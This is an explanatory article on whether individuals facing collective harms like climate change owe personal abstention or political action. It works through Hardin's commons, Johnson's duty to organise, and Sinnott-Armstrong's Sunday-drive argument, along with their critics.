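# Duties to Promote Collective Political Solutions Instead of Personal Abstention

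## What is a tragedy of the commons, and what can one person do about it?

Some harms occur only because very many people act the same way. One car adds almost nothing to global warming, and one boat takes a trivial share of a fish stock, but a billion cars or a few thousand boats can do serious damage. Moral philosophers disagree about what such a harm requires of one person. Many people's first answer is that she should cut her own contribution to a level that everyone could share, whatever others do. Since the early 2000s, philosophers writing on climate change have defended a rival answer, that her main duty is political. On this view, she should press for a law, treaty or other arrangement that changes everyone's behaviour at once, and abstaining on her own is at best a minor part of what she owes.

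Much of the debate starts from a simple model, a pasture that its own users ruin.

### Hardin's pasture

A commons is a resource that several parties share, such as a meadow or the whales of the Southern Ocean. The philosopher Baylor Johnson also counts the world's biological diversity as a commons. A resource is subtractable if overuse can reduce or destroy the benefits it supplies. Pastures and fisheries are subtractable, but a radio broadcast is not, because one more listener takes nothing from the others. Users are independent if they have no agreement about how much each may take. In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, Johnson (2003) defines the tragedy as a situation in which many independent users benefit from a subtractable resource and their combined use threatens it. He adds that no single user takes enough to do damage alone, so the definition excludes a factory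 that poisons a lake by itself.

The name and the story come from the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which he asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. For centuries war, poaching and disease keep the herds small, and the grass recovers. Once the herds reach the limit of what the land can carry, each herdsman considers what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds of its sale, which Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does every other herdsman, which led Hardin to conclude that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

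Pollution has the same structure in reverse, because users put things like sewage, fumes and waste heat into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner finds that his share of the harm from his waste is less than the cost of cleaning it up. A community can fence a pasture and give it an owner, but it can't readily fence the air, so Hardin thought preventing pollution required coercive laws or taxes.

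Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, gives a real example of a fence protecting pasture. Satellite photographs from 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. It was a private ranch full of grass, whose owners had divided it into five parts and moved their animals to a new part each year, giving each part four years to recover. Outside the fence, where nomads grazed their herds freely, the ground cover was devastated. One ranch is weak evidence for a general law, and Johnson himself stresses that people who share a resource often avoid the tragedy by agreeing on rules.

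### Ten herders

In a tragedy of the commons, the shared loss has to exceed the private gain. Hardin's figures, read literally, don't meet this condition. If an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and all the herdsmen together a loss of 1, the group is exactly as well off as before.

Suppose ten herders use a pasture that is already at its limit. An extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but lowers the pasture's total yield by 2, a loss the ten share equally at 0.2 each. The owner has a net gain of 0.8, his nine neighbours lose 1.8 between them, and the group loses 1 overall. This table gives the results, measured against a pasture with no extra animals.

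| What happens | Each herder who adds an animal | Each herder who holds back | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds an animal | none | 0 | 0 |
| One herder adds one | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| All ten add one | −1 | none | −10 |
| Nine add one and one holds back | −0.8 | −1.8 | −9 |

A herder ends up 0.8 better off if he adds his animal, whatever the others do. But if all ten add theirs, each ends at minus 1, worse off than if none had. A herder who foresees this and holds back while the other nine add theirs ends at minus 1.8, the worst outcome in the table.

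In this example, his sacrifice still does some good. It leaves him 0.8 worse off and the other nine 1.8 better off in total, so the group loses 9 instead of 10. A purely selfish herder will not care about that, but a moral one might.

The herder's restraint helps only as long as nobody else uses the grass he spared. If a neighbour uses it to feed a second extra animal, the pasture again carries ten too many. The group is back at minus 10, the neighbour with two extra animals breaks even, and the herder who held back ends at minus 2. Johnson's model assumes that any user can take whatever another saves. He concedes that this assumption does not fit every real commons. Spared grass gives other herders an incentive to add animals, but a person who cuts her carbon dioxide emissions gives nobody else an incentive to emit more.

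Much of the later dispute depends on whether others take up whatever one person leaves. If they do, her restraint only benefits the least scrupulous among them. Otherwise it does some good, though she gives something up, and anyone who calls it pointless needs a further argument.

### The no-difference problem

The further argument usually appeals to scale. When one of ten herders holds back, he leaves 2 units of grass, or 0.2 for each neighbour, who might well notice it. Divided equally among ten million, the same 2 units come to far less than a mouthful each. The no-difference problem is the question of why a person should act when the outcome seems the same either way.

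In *Responsibility in the Commons*, the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel (2015) illustrates a tragedy of the commons with catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. He supposes that a converter costs $300 and that every driver would willingly pay that much for clean air. The drivers are not greedy, but none of them has a reason to buy a converter on her own, since the smog would stay as it was. Vogel applies the same reasoning to his own 35-mile drive to work, in an area without public transport. He thinks he would be willing to give up his job if that ended global warming, but it would not. He claims that such a sacrifice lowers total welfare, because it leaves him worse off and nobody better off.

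That last claim does not follow from the structure of a commons, since the lone abstainer among the ten herders left the group better off by 1. The claim depends on treating a very small benefit as no benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that one converter gives each person in a city of a million cleaner air worth a tenth of a cent. The buyer pays $300 and gets back a tenth of a cent, while the city as a whole gets $1,000 worth of cleaner air, in portions too small for anyone to detect. Whether she has wasted her money or given her neighbours a generous gift depends on whether benefits too small to notice add up.

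A 1975 thought experiment by Jonathan Glover, retold by Vogel, suggests that an act can be wrong even if it does no one person noticeable harm. A hundred starving villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred raiders each take one villager's bowl, and the villagers die. At the next village, the raiders try to be more scrupulous, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, so no raider noticeably harms any one villager. But the bowls are still emptied and the villagers still starve, so it is hard to believe that the change of method made the raid innocent.

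Vogel accepts the verdict on the raiders but doubts that it applies to ordinary polluters. The raiders planned the theft together and intended its result. If a hundred hungry strangers had each taken one bean from every bowl, unaware of one another, people would regret the outcome but blame the strangers much less. Drivers fall between these cases, because they have no common plan but most of them know that millions of others are driving too.

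Another reply is that harm may increase only at certain thresholds, so that most contributions change nothing but a rare one sets off a large loss. A person who cannot tell which kind hers will be then takes a small risk of doing great damage. The political theorist Elizabeth Cripps discusses this reply under the heading of the "no difference challenge". Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, notes that the challenge applies to voting and marching as well as to cutting emissions, which is awkward for anyone who recommends voting and marching over cutting emissions.

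The problem is morally pressing because of the idea that nobody has to make a sacrifice she knows to be futile, which the philosopher Mark Budolfson calls familiar and, when properly understood, true. Restraint by one person is often a sacrifice, but there is disagreement about whether it is futile.

### Alone, together or under a rule

"Abstaining" can mean quite different things, and the case against doing it alone does not automatically count against doing it with others.

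Unilateral restraint means cutting one's own contribution to a collective harm without assurance that others will do the same. The herder who ends at minus 1.8 and the driver who buys a converter before any law requires one both practise it.

Organised abstention is restraint that people agree to undertake together, as in a boycott or a strike. Whether it leaves them better off depends on how many join. If six of the ten herders agree to add no animals and keep their word, while the other four add one each, the six end at minus 0.8. That is better than the minus 1 they would each have had if everyone had overgrazed, even though the four outsiders benefit from their restraint. Five members would be no better off than if everyone overgrazed, and fewer than five would be worse off. The pact is also fragile, because any member who quietly breaks it gains 0.8. If there are no penalties, his only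 reasons to keep it are his conscience and the other members' opinion of him.

A collective scheme is a law, treaty or other agreed arrangement that coordinates everyone's behaviour and deters cheating. Suppose the ten herders agree on a fine of 1 for each extra animal. An owner who adds one now ends up 0.2 worse off instead of 0.8 better off, so nobody adds any and the pasture survives. Any fine above 0.8 would deter them. Hardin called such arrangements "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". One of his examples was the parking meter, which discourages shoppers from occupying a space all day without forbidding it. Johnson's examples include green taxes and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He says an effective scheme has rules of use, a way to monitor compliance, sanctions, and a procedure for amending all of these, and that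 it can rest on custom as easily as on statute.

Besides deterring overuse, a scheme assures each user that others will match her restraint. In Vogel's example, a law requiring converters guarantees each driver that her $300 will count together with everyone else's, without making drivers do anything they were unwilling to do. Once such a scheme is running, a person who evades it is free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without doing her own share. Johnson and Cripps both hold that she then has a duty to do her part. Her duty is harder to determine when no scheme exists yet.

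### A duty to press for rules

Two terms from moral philosophy help describe what a person might owe in that case. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, leaves open how much one must do and when. A pro tanto duty counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, as when a stranger's need for an ambulance outweighs a promise to meet a friend.

Johnson, Cripps and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue in different ways that, when a collective harm is under way and no adequate scheme exists, an individual's main duty is to help bring about coordinated action rather than to cut her own contribution alone. Johnson argues from the incentives of the commons, which he thinks give one person's restraint no reasonable prospect of success, and he regards the duty to organise as an imperfect duty. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveys the moral principles that might require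 a person to reduce her emissions and finds none he can defend. He holds that governments have the duty to deal with climate change, and that citizens have the duty to get them to do it. Cripps starts from a duty that people hold together, to organise as needed to limit the harm, and asks how each of them can best serve it.

None of the three treats personal restraint as wrong in general. Johnson thinks it usually permissible and perhaps praiseworthy, and Cripps counts cutting one's own carbon footprint as one way to promote wider change. Organised abstention can also serve the political duty. *It's Not My Fault* includes boycotting companies that contribute heavily to warming, alongside protest and voting, among the options for a citizen whose government fails to act. Not everyone who accepts a shared responsibility for the harm gives politics priority. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility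 for Collective Climate Change Harms*, accepts Cripps's premise that emitters are together responsible for the harms of climate change and infers from it that each has a primary duty to reduce her own emissions.

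## Why does Baylor Johnson say the duty is to organise rather than to cut back?

Johnson rejects what he calls the standard answer, that each user of a threatened commons should cut back whatever the others do. He understands its appeal, since people admire those who stood alone against evils that whole societies accepted, such as slavery. But he thinks the standard answer confuses cutting back alone with cutting back as one of many under a common plan.

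### The argument in steps

Johnson does not number his premises, but his argument can be set out like this.

1. In a tragedy of the commons, no one person's use harms the resource. Only the total does.
2. So the only reason for unilateral restraint is to help avert the tragedy.
3. Unilateral restraint has no reasonable prospect of averting the tragedy, or of helping to avert it.
4. Nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that has no reasonable prospect of achieving its purpose.
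5. So nobody has a duty of unilateral restraint.
6. Everyone has a general duty to promote the common good, which includes protecting a commons that people depend on.
7. Working for a collective scheme does have a reasonable prospect of protecting the commons.
8. So each user's duty is to work for such a scheme, and to keep to it once it is running.

Johnson mostly argues that individual restraint won't work. Each herder on a shared pasture knows that he would lose more than he gained by holding back, and that every other herder faces the same prospect. Yet nearly all of them would have to hold back to save the pasture. Johnson adds that where people live off the commons, conscientious users tend to go out of business and leave the resource to those who don't know or don't care.

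Johnson claims only that organising meets no built-in obstacle of this kind, not that it will succeed. This is partly because nobody can take the results of another person's campaigning the way a neighbour can take the grass someone else has spared. The duty to organise may also require someone to act alone at first, since someone has to propose an agreement.

### The rules of the commons game

Many real commons survive, and Johnson needs to explain how. He treats Hardin's pasture as a game in which ruin is certain as long as every rule holds. The rules are that players care only about what they get out of the commons and can communicate only by using more or less of it. They share the pasture but not the herds, so each player's gains and sacrifices are his own, while everyone shares the effect on the grass. Any player may also take whatever another saves.

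Real people often break the rule about motives because they have scruples, care what the neighbours think, hope to leave the world better and fear retaliation. Johnson allows that the rule may still be roughly true where the gains from overuse are large, or where the harm seems uncertain or will fall mainly on future generations.

The rule about communication is even easier to break, because herders can warn one another, propose quotas and agree on penalties. By doing so they can change the rules about who bears the losses and who may take what is saved, which no herder can change alone.

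Johnson's best explanation of why lone restraint fails is that a herder who merely reduces his herd acts as if he were forbidden to talk to the other herders, although nobody has forbidden it. His neighbours may not notice that his herd is slightly smaller, and if they do, they cannot tell whether he is making a point or is short of money.

Experimental evidence supports the importance of talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, a laboratory study of a shared resource, compared two remedies for overuse. One let participants punish each other, and the other let them talk and make informal agreements that nobody could enforce. The agreements worked significantly better than punishment, which raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not participants could also make agreements.

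That result also counts somewhat against Johnson, who holds that every successful agreement includes monitoring and sanctions. But penalties that players impose on one another at will are a poor substitute for penalties that a group has adopted in its rules. *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, which also reports experiments, points to fishers, irrigators and herders who, without an outside authority, have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke their commitments. Sanctions may therefore matter a good deal in practice even where no state imposes them.

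### A murderer, a poisoner and a crowd with pebbles

One might object that if the futility of restraint cancels the duty to hold back, it also excuses murderers, since no murderer can stop other people from murdering. Johnson replies that each murder has its own victim, whom the murderer would spare by holding back, whatever other people do.

The case of a slow poisoner is closer to the commons, because no single dose does harm and only the total kills. But the poisoner gives all the doses himself, so he can be certain of saving his victim by stopping, whereas a herder controls only his own small part of the total grazing.

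Johnson has more difficulty with the case of a crowd throwing pebbles. People throw them one at a time onto a pile on top of an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, but enough of them will crush him, and nobody can save him just by refusing to throw. Most people would still say that throwing a pebble is wrong. Johnson agrees that the case matches the commons in all these respects, so he considers three other features of a typical commons that the pebble case may lack.

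A herder who holds back loses income, but a person who keeps a pebble in her pocket normally loses nothing. Johnson argues that restraint with little chance of success is more sensible when it requires little sacrifice, and that its chances are also better then, because more people will join in. He then imagines a dictator who imprisons or kills anyone who refuses to throw. Johnson would admire those who refused and would tend to excuse those who threw, but he concludes that a large sacrifice weakens the duty without removing it. This limits his conclusion about the commons, since some cuts in a person's emissions require very little sacrifice.

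Another feature is that other people may take up whatever one person leaves. Suppose the dictator pays for each pebble, so that someone else picks up and throws every pebble that a scrupulous person drops. One tireless thrower could then kill the man without help. Johnson gives this feature little weight. He says greed is no excuse for helping to kill someone, though he sympathises with people who need the reward to feed their families.

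That leaves the absence of an agreement, on which Johnson's argument mainly rests. People already agree that nobody should contribute to the death of an innocent person, and Johnson thinks that widely accepted moral beliefs work as collective agreements. Anyone who throws a pebble breaks such an agreement, but a herder does not, because his way of grazing was harmless until conditions changed, and agreement on new limits takes time to form. In 2003, Johnson saw no public consensus that people had to change the habits that produce greenhouse gases, let alone that those habits were immoral.

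### Is a shared moral belief an agreement?

This answer changes the basis of Johnson's argument. The numbered steps depend on futility, but his verdict on the pebbles depends on whether an agreement exists, and an agreement can exist even where restraint is futile. In a crowd whose members all know that killing is wrong but are throwing anyway, one woman's refusal will not save the man, so her restraint is as futile as the herder's. Johnson still thinks it would be wrong for her to throw, so he needs to explain why futility cancels the herder's duty but not hers.

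Johnson could say that she would be free riding, since she is protected by a rule against killing and would be breaking it herself. The herder has no such protection, because there is no rule about grazing. This distinguishes the two cases, but it makes her offence unfairness to the people who keep the rule, when the man under the pile surely has the stronger complaint.

It is also unclear what the existing agreement covers. Nobody has ever agreed on a rule about pebbles in particular. Johnson relies on a general rule against contributing to harm, and if that rule forbids throwing a single pebble, it seems to forbid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide as well. He can't easily object that one tonne is harmless by itself, because by his own description one pebble is too. He could say that most people don't yet think the rule covers their emissions, but then a person's duty depends on how many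 of her contemporaries have seen the connection, and it is weakest where denial is most common.

Johnson openly accepts the uncomfortable consequence that nobody would have a duty to refrain from throwing pebbles if refraining required a sacrifice, others used every pebble left lying, and no agreement prohibited throwing. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to doubt his conclusion about the pasture.

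The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a harsher verdict on a similar case. In his example of the Harmless Torturers, as the New Statesman retells it, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up a thousand instruments by one notch. The victims end up in severe pain, though no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit explained that an act can be wrong because of what a group of people do together. On that view, the pebble throwers act wrongly whether or not they had an agreement.

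Parfit (1988) later gave up this explanation in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, where he wrote that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". That leaves open whether the torturers act wrongly, but it shifts the focus back to what each act does by itself, which is the subject of Johnson's first premise.

### How harmless is one more animal?

Johnson's own table of payoffs fits badly with the claim that single uses are harmless. In the table, X is the number of animals on the pasture. A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 1/X, and one who removes an animal loses 1 and gains 1/X. With 100 animals on the pasture, a herder who removes one gets back 0.01.

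The herder loses more than he gains, as the table is meant to show. But his gain of 0.01 is more than nothing, and Johnson says that every other herder shares in the improvement. So removing an animal does some good, and adding one does some harm.

A tragedy of the commons also requires the shared loss to be greater than the owner's gain, and in Johnson's figures, as in Hardin's, it isn't. Once the figures are corrected, an owner who adds an animal takes more from his neighbours than he gains for himself, so it is hard to call his choice harmless.

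Perhaps damage begins only when the herds pass some limit. Elizabeth Kahn gives this idea its best defence in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*. She points out that an extra sheep can sometimes improve the land, and that nobody can pick out the animal that ruined it because they all graze at the same time. This may be true of a pasture, but it shows only that nobody knows which animal makes a difference, not that none does.

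The philosopher Garrett Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, makes the corresponding point about emissions. Some of the harms are deaths, which can't be divided into tiny amounts, so harm can't rise perfectly smoothly with greenhouse gases. If it did, each person's emissions might add too little harm to anyone to matter. Instead, harm may rise at thresholds, where a rare emission sets off an extra storm or epidemic. Or the weather may be chaotic, so that one person's emissions could cause a dangerous storm or prevent one, with harmful effects somewhat more likely. Either way, someone who emits exposes others to a risk.

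Cullity also quantifies the risk. An average person in a high-emitting country produces about one two-billionth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. He projects that climate change will cause 540,000 deaths a year for 1,000 years, or 540 million in all. He estimates that the average person's share for a lifetime of emissions is about a quarter of a death, plus about 290 instances of serious harm, such as losing a livelihood.

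This figure is rough and depends heavily on the assumption that deaths will continue at the same rate for a thousand years. Cullity himself doubts that it settles what one person owes, because governments and others bear more of the responsibility. Even so, it gives a reason for restraint that Johnson's second premise rules out. A person might cut her emissions to reduce the danger she poses to others, even with no hope of averting the tragedy as a whole.

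Johnson comes close to admitting this near the end of his paper, where he writes that personal cuts do some good, typically "a drop in the bucket". His first premise would be easier to defend if it were only that one person's use does too little harm to justify a large sacrifice. His conclusion would then depend on weighing what a person gives up against the good it does, and the result could differ between a herder's livelihood and a heated patio.

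### Emissions that nobody else takes up

Johnson's reasons for calling restraint futile also apply less well to the climate than to the pasture, since he concedes that nobody has an incentive to emit more when another person emits less. The philosopher Ingmar Persson (2015), in *Climate Change*, likewise warns of "significant disanalogies" between the tragedy of the commons and cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

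If a driver buys less petrol, the price may fall very slightly and somebody else may buy a little more. One could try to repair the argument with this effect, but it would cancel the driver's whole saving only if the total amount sold stayed fixed, which Johnson does not claim.

In the climate case, a person who cuts back still bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with everyone, so Johnson can still say that too few people will follow her example. That supports his claim that her restraint will not avert climate change, but not the further claim that it contributes nothing to preventing harm, because less warming causes less damage. By contrast, when a fishery collapses, the boats that held back may have saved nothing.

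Someone might accept all this and still say that political action is enough. Cullity calls this the Deflection Argument and compares it with Johnson's position. He illustrates it with London's coal fires. The Great Smog of 1952 caused 12,000 extra deaths by one estimate, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956. According to the Deflection Argument, the victims had a complaint against the legislators but not against individual householders, so anyone who supported changing the law could keep her fire burning until it changed.

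Cullity accepts the argument's claim that people have reason to join a worthwhile common effort, even if their own part makes no significant difference. But he denies that this reason cancels their reason not to endanger others. For example, a householder who campaigned for clean air would still have had to justify the smoke she produced.

Cullity also objects that campaigning is only one of the shared efforts a person could join. Some people pay for offsets, which fund reductions elsewhere to balance their own emissions. He estimates that if 400,000 people each paid about $500 a year to offset their lifetime emissions, they could expect to prevent at least 100,000 deaths. He concludes that most well-off people act wrongly if they refuse to join in. His argument depends on offsets working, and he assumes only that some do. Still, he shows that Johnson's choice between lone restraint and a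 scheme that covers everyone is incomplete, because many people may already be reducing the harm together before any such scheme exists.

### Why protect this commons?

None of these objections applies to the duty to organise itself. Kahn accepts that duty and Johnson's reason for it, which is a general duty to promote the common good. But if that were the only reason, a herder would seem to have no more reason to save his own pasture than a passer-by does, and he might promote the common good just as well by teaching children to read.

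Kahn adds a duty to take reasonable precautions against contributing to harm. A person who puts on a firework display has to take safety measures that her neighbours don't, because the danger comes from her fireworks. Kahn argues that people whose animals are wearing out a pasture likewise have to do more to protect it than bystanders do. A herder could be certain of not contributing only if he removed all his animals. That is too much to ask of someone who feeds his family from them, so his precaution should be to work for an agreement.

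Cutting back is also a precaution, but Kahn considers it a weaker one. It protects the pasture only if almost everyone does it, whereas a critical mass of users may be enough to set up an agreement and a way of enforcing it. An agreement can also settle how many animals each herder should keep, which is hard for him to work out alone. Equal numbers may be unfair to a large family or to a neighbour with no other way to earn a living, so he would need to know a great deal about everyone's circumstances to work out his own share.

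This strengthens Johnson's case for organising, but it gives less support to people who organise and change nothing else. If the duty is to take precautions against contributing to harm, an easy cut in one's own use may also be a reasonable precaution. Kahn allows that people may have a duty to make such cuts, particularly where restraint requires little sacrifice and each contribution makes matters worse.

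### What restraint is still good for

Johnson thinks cutting back is wrong only if it severely deprives the person or her dependants, or if it replaces organising. In other cases, he gives three reasons for doing it.

Personal cutbacks may make a person feel better. Organising is slow and its results are uncertain, so she may find it easier to persevere if she has done something definite about her own consumption.

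Personal cutbacks may also be a form of what Johnson calls pioneering. People who have lived without cars know where a town most needs buses, and people who have tried solar houses can report whether they work in a particular place. Johnson adds that, in rare cases, a new technology that individuals can buy might solve a problem without any agreement.

Johnson's remaining reason for restraint is that it can show sincerity. Many people think it hypocritical to urge everyone to make a sacrifice that one hasn't made oneself. Johnson thinks they are mistaken, but an organiser still has to persuade them, and her own example may impress them.

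This last reason weakens his earlier claim that a person who only cuts her use is hardly communicating with anyone. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin challenges that claim in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), a reply to Johnson, arguing that personal reductions can have communicative value and can make a collective problem easier to solve by changing its structure. Kahn finds this plausible. On her account, a herder who reduces his herd, explains why and shows disapproval of those who don't is already trying to establish an informal agreement, so his restraint is part of organising.

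Johnson also worries that restraint is too comfortable. A person who turns down her heating decides how much to give up, and nobody presses her to do more. If she joins a campaign, others may ask for more time and money than she had planned to give, and she may see no progress for years. He calls personal cuts a "seduction we should resist" because people may settle for them and neglect politics, though he offers no data on whether they do.

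## Why does Walter Sinnott-Armstrong deny a duty to give up a Sunday drive?

Johnson's case against one person restraining themselves alone depends on how a commons works, and it is weaker in cases like the climate, where nobody uses what one person leaves. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on a commons. In *It's Not My Fault*, he considers a single act, driving a fuel-hungry sport utility vehicle just for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. He looks for a moral principle that would make the drive wrong and rejects every candidate.

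Sinnott-Armstrong picks this drive because it is hard to justify. The driver isn't going to work or buying food, and she could have driven the same roads in a hybrid, though with less feeling of power. If even she violates no obligation, an ordinary commuter can hardly violate one. He admits that such acts feel wrong to him too, but he doesn't trust the feeling without a principle to support it.

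### A narrow denial

Sinnott-Armstrong denies that the driver violates a moral obligation. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, a later defence of the same view, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) explain that someone who violates a moral requirement without an excuse does wrong and becomes liable to condemnation, anger or guilt. "Joyguzzling" is their word for driving a gas guzzler purely for pleasure.

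Sinnott-Armstrong grants that staying at home may be better, or even morally ideal, and that people who save fuel deserve praise. *It's Not My Fault* also allows that it may be right to publicly condemn the general practice of wasteful driving. People who make a habit of it should perhaps feel guilty and ashamed, and bring up their children to feel the same. But he denies that anyone can justifiably accuse a particular driver of violating an obligation by going out this Sunday.

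This position is awkward because guilt is normally the feeling of having done wrong. If a regular joyrider ought to feel guilty, she can fairly ask what wrong she did. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that guilt is useful because people who feel it burn less fuel, but then it is only a way of managing her behaviour and needn't reflect any wrong she did.

### The unsafe bridge

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments have obligations to address climate change, and that the United States has a special obligation to limit it and help people adapt. He uses the example of an unsafe bridge to show that a citizen doesn't automatically inherit such obligations. If the government ought to repair the bridge but does nothing, a resident has no obligation to repair it herself, or even to fill one crack, although the bridge would be sound if everyone filled one. Her obligation is to encourage the government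 to do its job.

Some public duties do pass to individuals. The University of Colorado's *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, a teaching handout, compares the bridge case with one in which a government stops teaching children to read. Sinnott-Armstrong allows that a parent would then plausibly have to teach her own children. So the bridge case shows only that a government's duty doesn't always pass to its citizens, and he still has to show that climate change is more like the bridge case than the reading case. One reason to think so is that a parent can teach her child without anyone else's help, while filling one crack leaves the bridge as dangerous as before.

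But the resident didn't make the cracks, whereas the driver adds to the problem that her government is failing to solve. She is more like someone who drives a heavy lorry back and forth across the damaged bridge for fun. That person may have a duty to stay off the bridge even if he has no duty to repair it.

Governments also differ in whether their emissions alone make a difference to the climate. According to the handout, some climate change would probably still occur if the United States were the only country emitting. It is harder to say the same of smaller governments. Montana used the Sunday driver's defence when it argued, unsuccessfully, in court that it was not liable to its young citizens because the climate would be no different if the state stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether.

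In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong says that citizens' political duties include supporting candidates who would change policy. Efficient cars, insulated houses and a private windmill are good things, but they do little or nothing to stop global warming. He even thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working for a law against Sunday driving than to stay at home and do nothing to change the law. He doesn't regard this as hypocrisy. Someone who opposes a tax break may still claim it, because refusing it would leave her poorer without changing the policy.

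### Does the drive harm anyone?

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the drive does not violate the most obvious principle against it, the obligation not to harm others. The driver would clearly violate that obligation if her exhaust went straight into one person's lungs. But her drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will happen even if she stays at home and would not happen if she were the only person driving.

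Sinnott-Armstrong recognises that an act can help to cause a harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth man who joins in still helps to cause the death. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that this is because he intends the harm and his act is unusual. Similarly, people call a struck match the cause of a fire, and not the oxygen the fire also needed, because oxygen is always there. A Sunday driver intends no harm and does nothing unusual, so on this account she is not a cause of climate change.

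Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, give a good counterexample. Arthur hates humanity and wants to damage the environment, so every Sunday he runs a big petrol engine behind his house for an hour. His act is malicious and odd. But if he and the joyrider emit the same amount, it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change and she doesn't. Malice makes Arthur a worse person, but it doesn't change the effect of his emissions. The sixth man at the cliff raises a similar problem. If he knows that the passenger will die anyway and pushes because he finds it amusing, he no longer intends the death, but few people would excuse him.

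Appealing to whether an act is unusual works no better. Skjerve and Lavik note that people could once have defended supporting slavery, or joining the Nazi party, by saying that everyone did it. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that owning a slave is enough by itself to harm that slave, however common it was. This reply works for the slave owner but not for the ordinary party member, whose joining, like the Sunday drive, made no difference.

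### A quart of water in a flood

A critic might say that the driver makes climate change worse, even if she doesn't cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong compares her to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding. He argues that climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and that no storm, flood or heat wave can be traced to one person's drive.

The University of Colorado handout compares the carbon dioxide from burning a gallon of fuel to one drop added to a flood a metre deep and five times the area of Central Park. Fifty years of weekly one-gallon drives would add a little over half a cup. This comparison measures carbon dioxide rather than suffering. A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be worth avoiding, as Cullity's estimate of a quarter of a death for a lifetime's emissions suggests.

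Sinnott-Armstrong also rejects the argument that the drive does harm indirectly, by setting an example or starting a habit. At most, the argument would apply to very popular people and those who easily become addicted. Climate change is also so large that the driver and everyone she might influence would together make no difference to it.

Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the charge that the driver wrongs others by putting them at risk. He replies that it isn't clear one drive raises the risk at all, just as plucking one hair never seems to make a man bald, and that she endangers no particular person. His main objection is that a ban on creating risks would forbid nearly everything, since even careful, sober driving can kill someone. This objection works only against an absolute ban. A rule against imposing risks for no good reason would permit driving to work and might well forbid the Sunday drive.

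### What if everyone did it?

Under other principles, the drive could be wrong even if it does no harm by itself. One is that an act is wrong if the results would be bad if everyone did it. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that it would be disastrous if nobody had children, but a person who decides not to have any does nothing wrong. His example defeats the principle as stated, but not a narrower one that covers only things too many people already do. The narrower principle wouldn't rule out deciding against children, since a person who does so knows that plenty of others will have them. It could still rule out the drive, because the driver knows that far too many others are burning fuel.

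Kant's test of universal law instead asks whether a person's plan would contradict itself if everyone adopted it. A lying promise fails, since nobody would believe promises if everyone lied when it suited them. Driving for fun passes, because everyone could do it without contradiction, however bad the results. But the result of the test depends heavily on how one describes the plan, and Skjerve and Lavik are not convinced that the joyrider's plan can be universalised.

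Sinnott-Armstrong also considers the idea that people should obey the laws their government ought to have passed. He agrees that fuel taxes should be higher, but he doesn't think this means a driver must send the government the difference now. Her payment would not help solve the problem, because a tax works by changing what everyone does.

Sinnott-Armstrong answers the appeal to virtue by asking why it is a vice to enjoy the drive if it harms nobody. One could say that the drive is wasteful, and that waste is a vice even when nobody suffers. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong would still reply that virtues are not moral requirements. A temperate person may burn less fuel than she is permitted to, just as a generous person gives more than she is required to.

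The remaining argument for the duty is that the driver belongs to a group whose members together do harm. Suppose everyone in an airport is talking loudly and some passengers miss their flights because they can't hear the announcements. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks one more traveller may talk loudly too, since the harm will happen anyway. Or suppose a government sends every citizen a $600 cheque, and will have to cut programmes for the poor if everyone cashes it. He thinks a person who knows that all the others will cash theirs may cash hers.

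A survey like this can't rule out a principle that nobody has thought of yet. It also tests each principle separately, but considerations too weak to create an obligation alone might create one together. In *Is Driving Fossil-Fuelled Cars Immoral?*, Duits draws on several ethical theories and suggests that much ordinary driving may be wrong, or at least needs serious moral assessment.

### The 2018 defence

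By 2018 critics had proposed more principles, and Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong answered them. They reject the arguments that joyguzzling does harm on average and that it exceeds a person's fair share of emissions, as well as the older arguments about harm and vice. They conclude only that no good reason "has yet been proposed" for thinking that joyguzzling violates a moral requirement.

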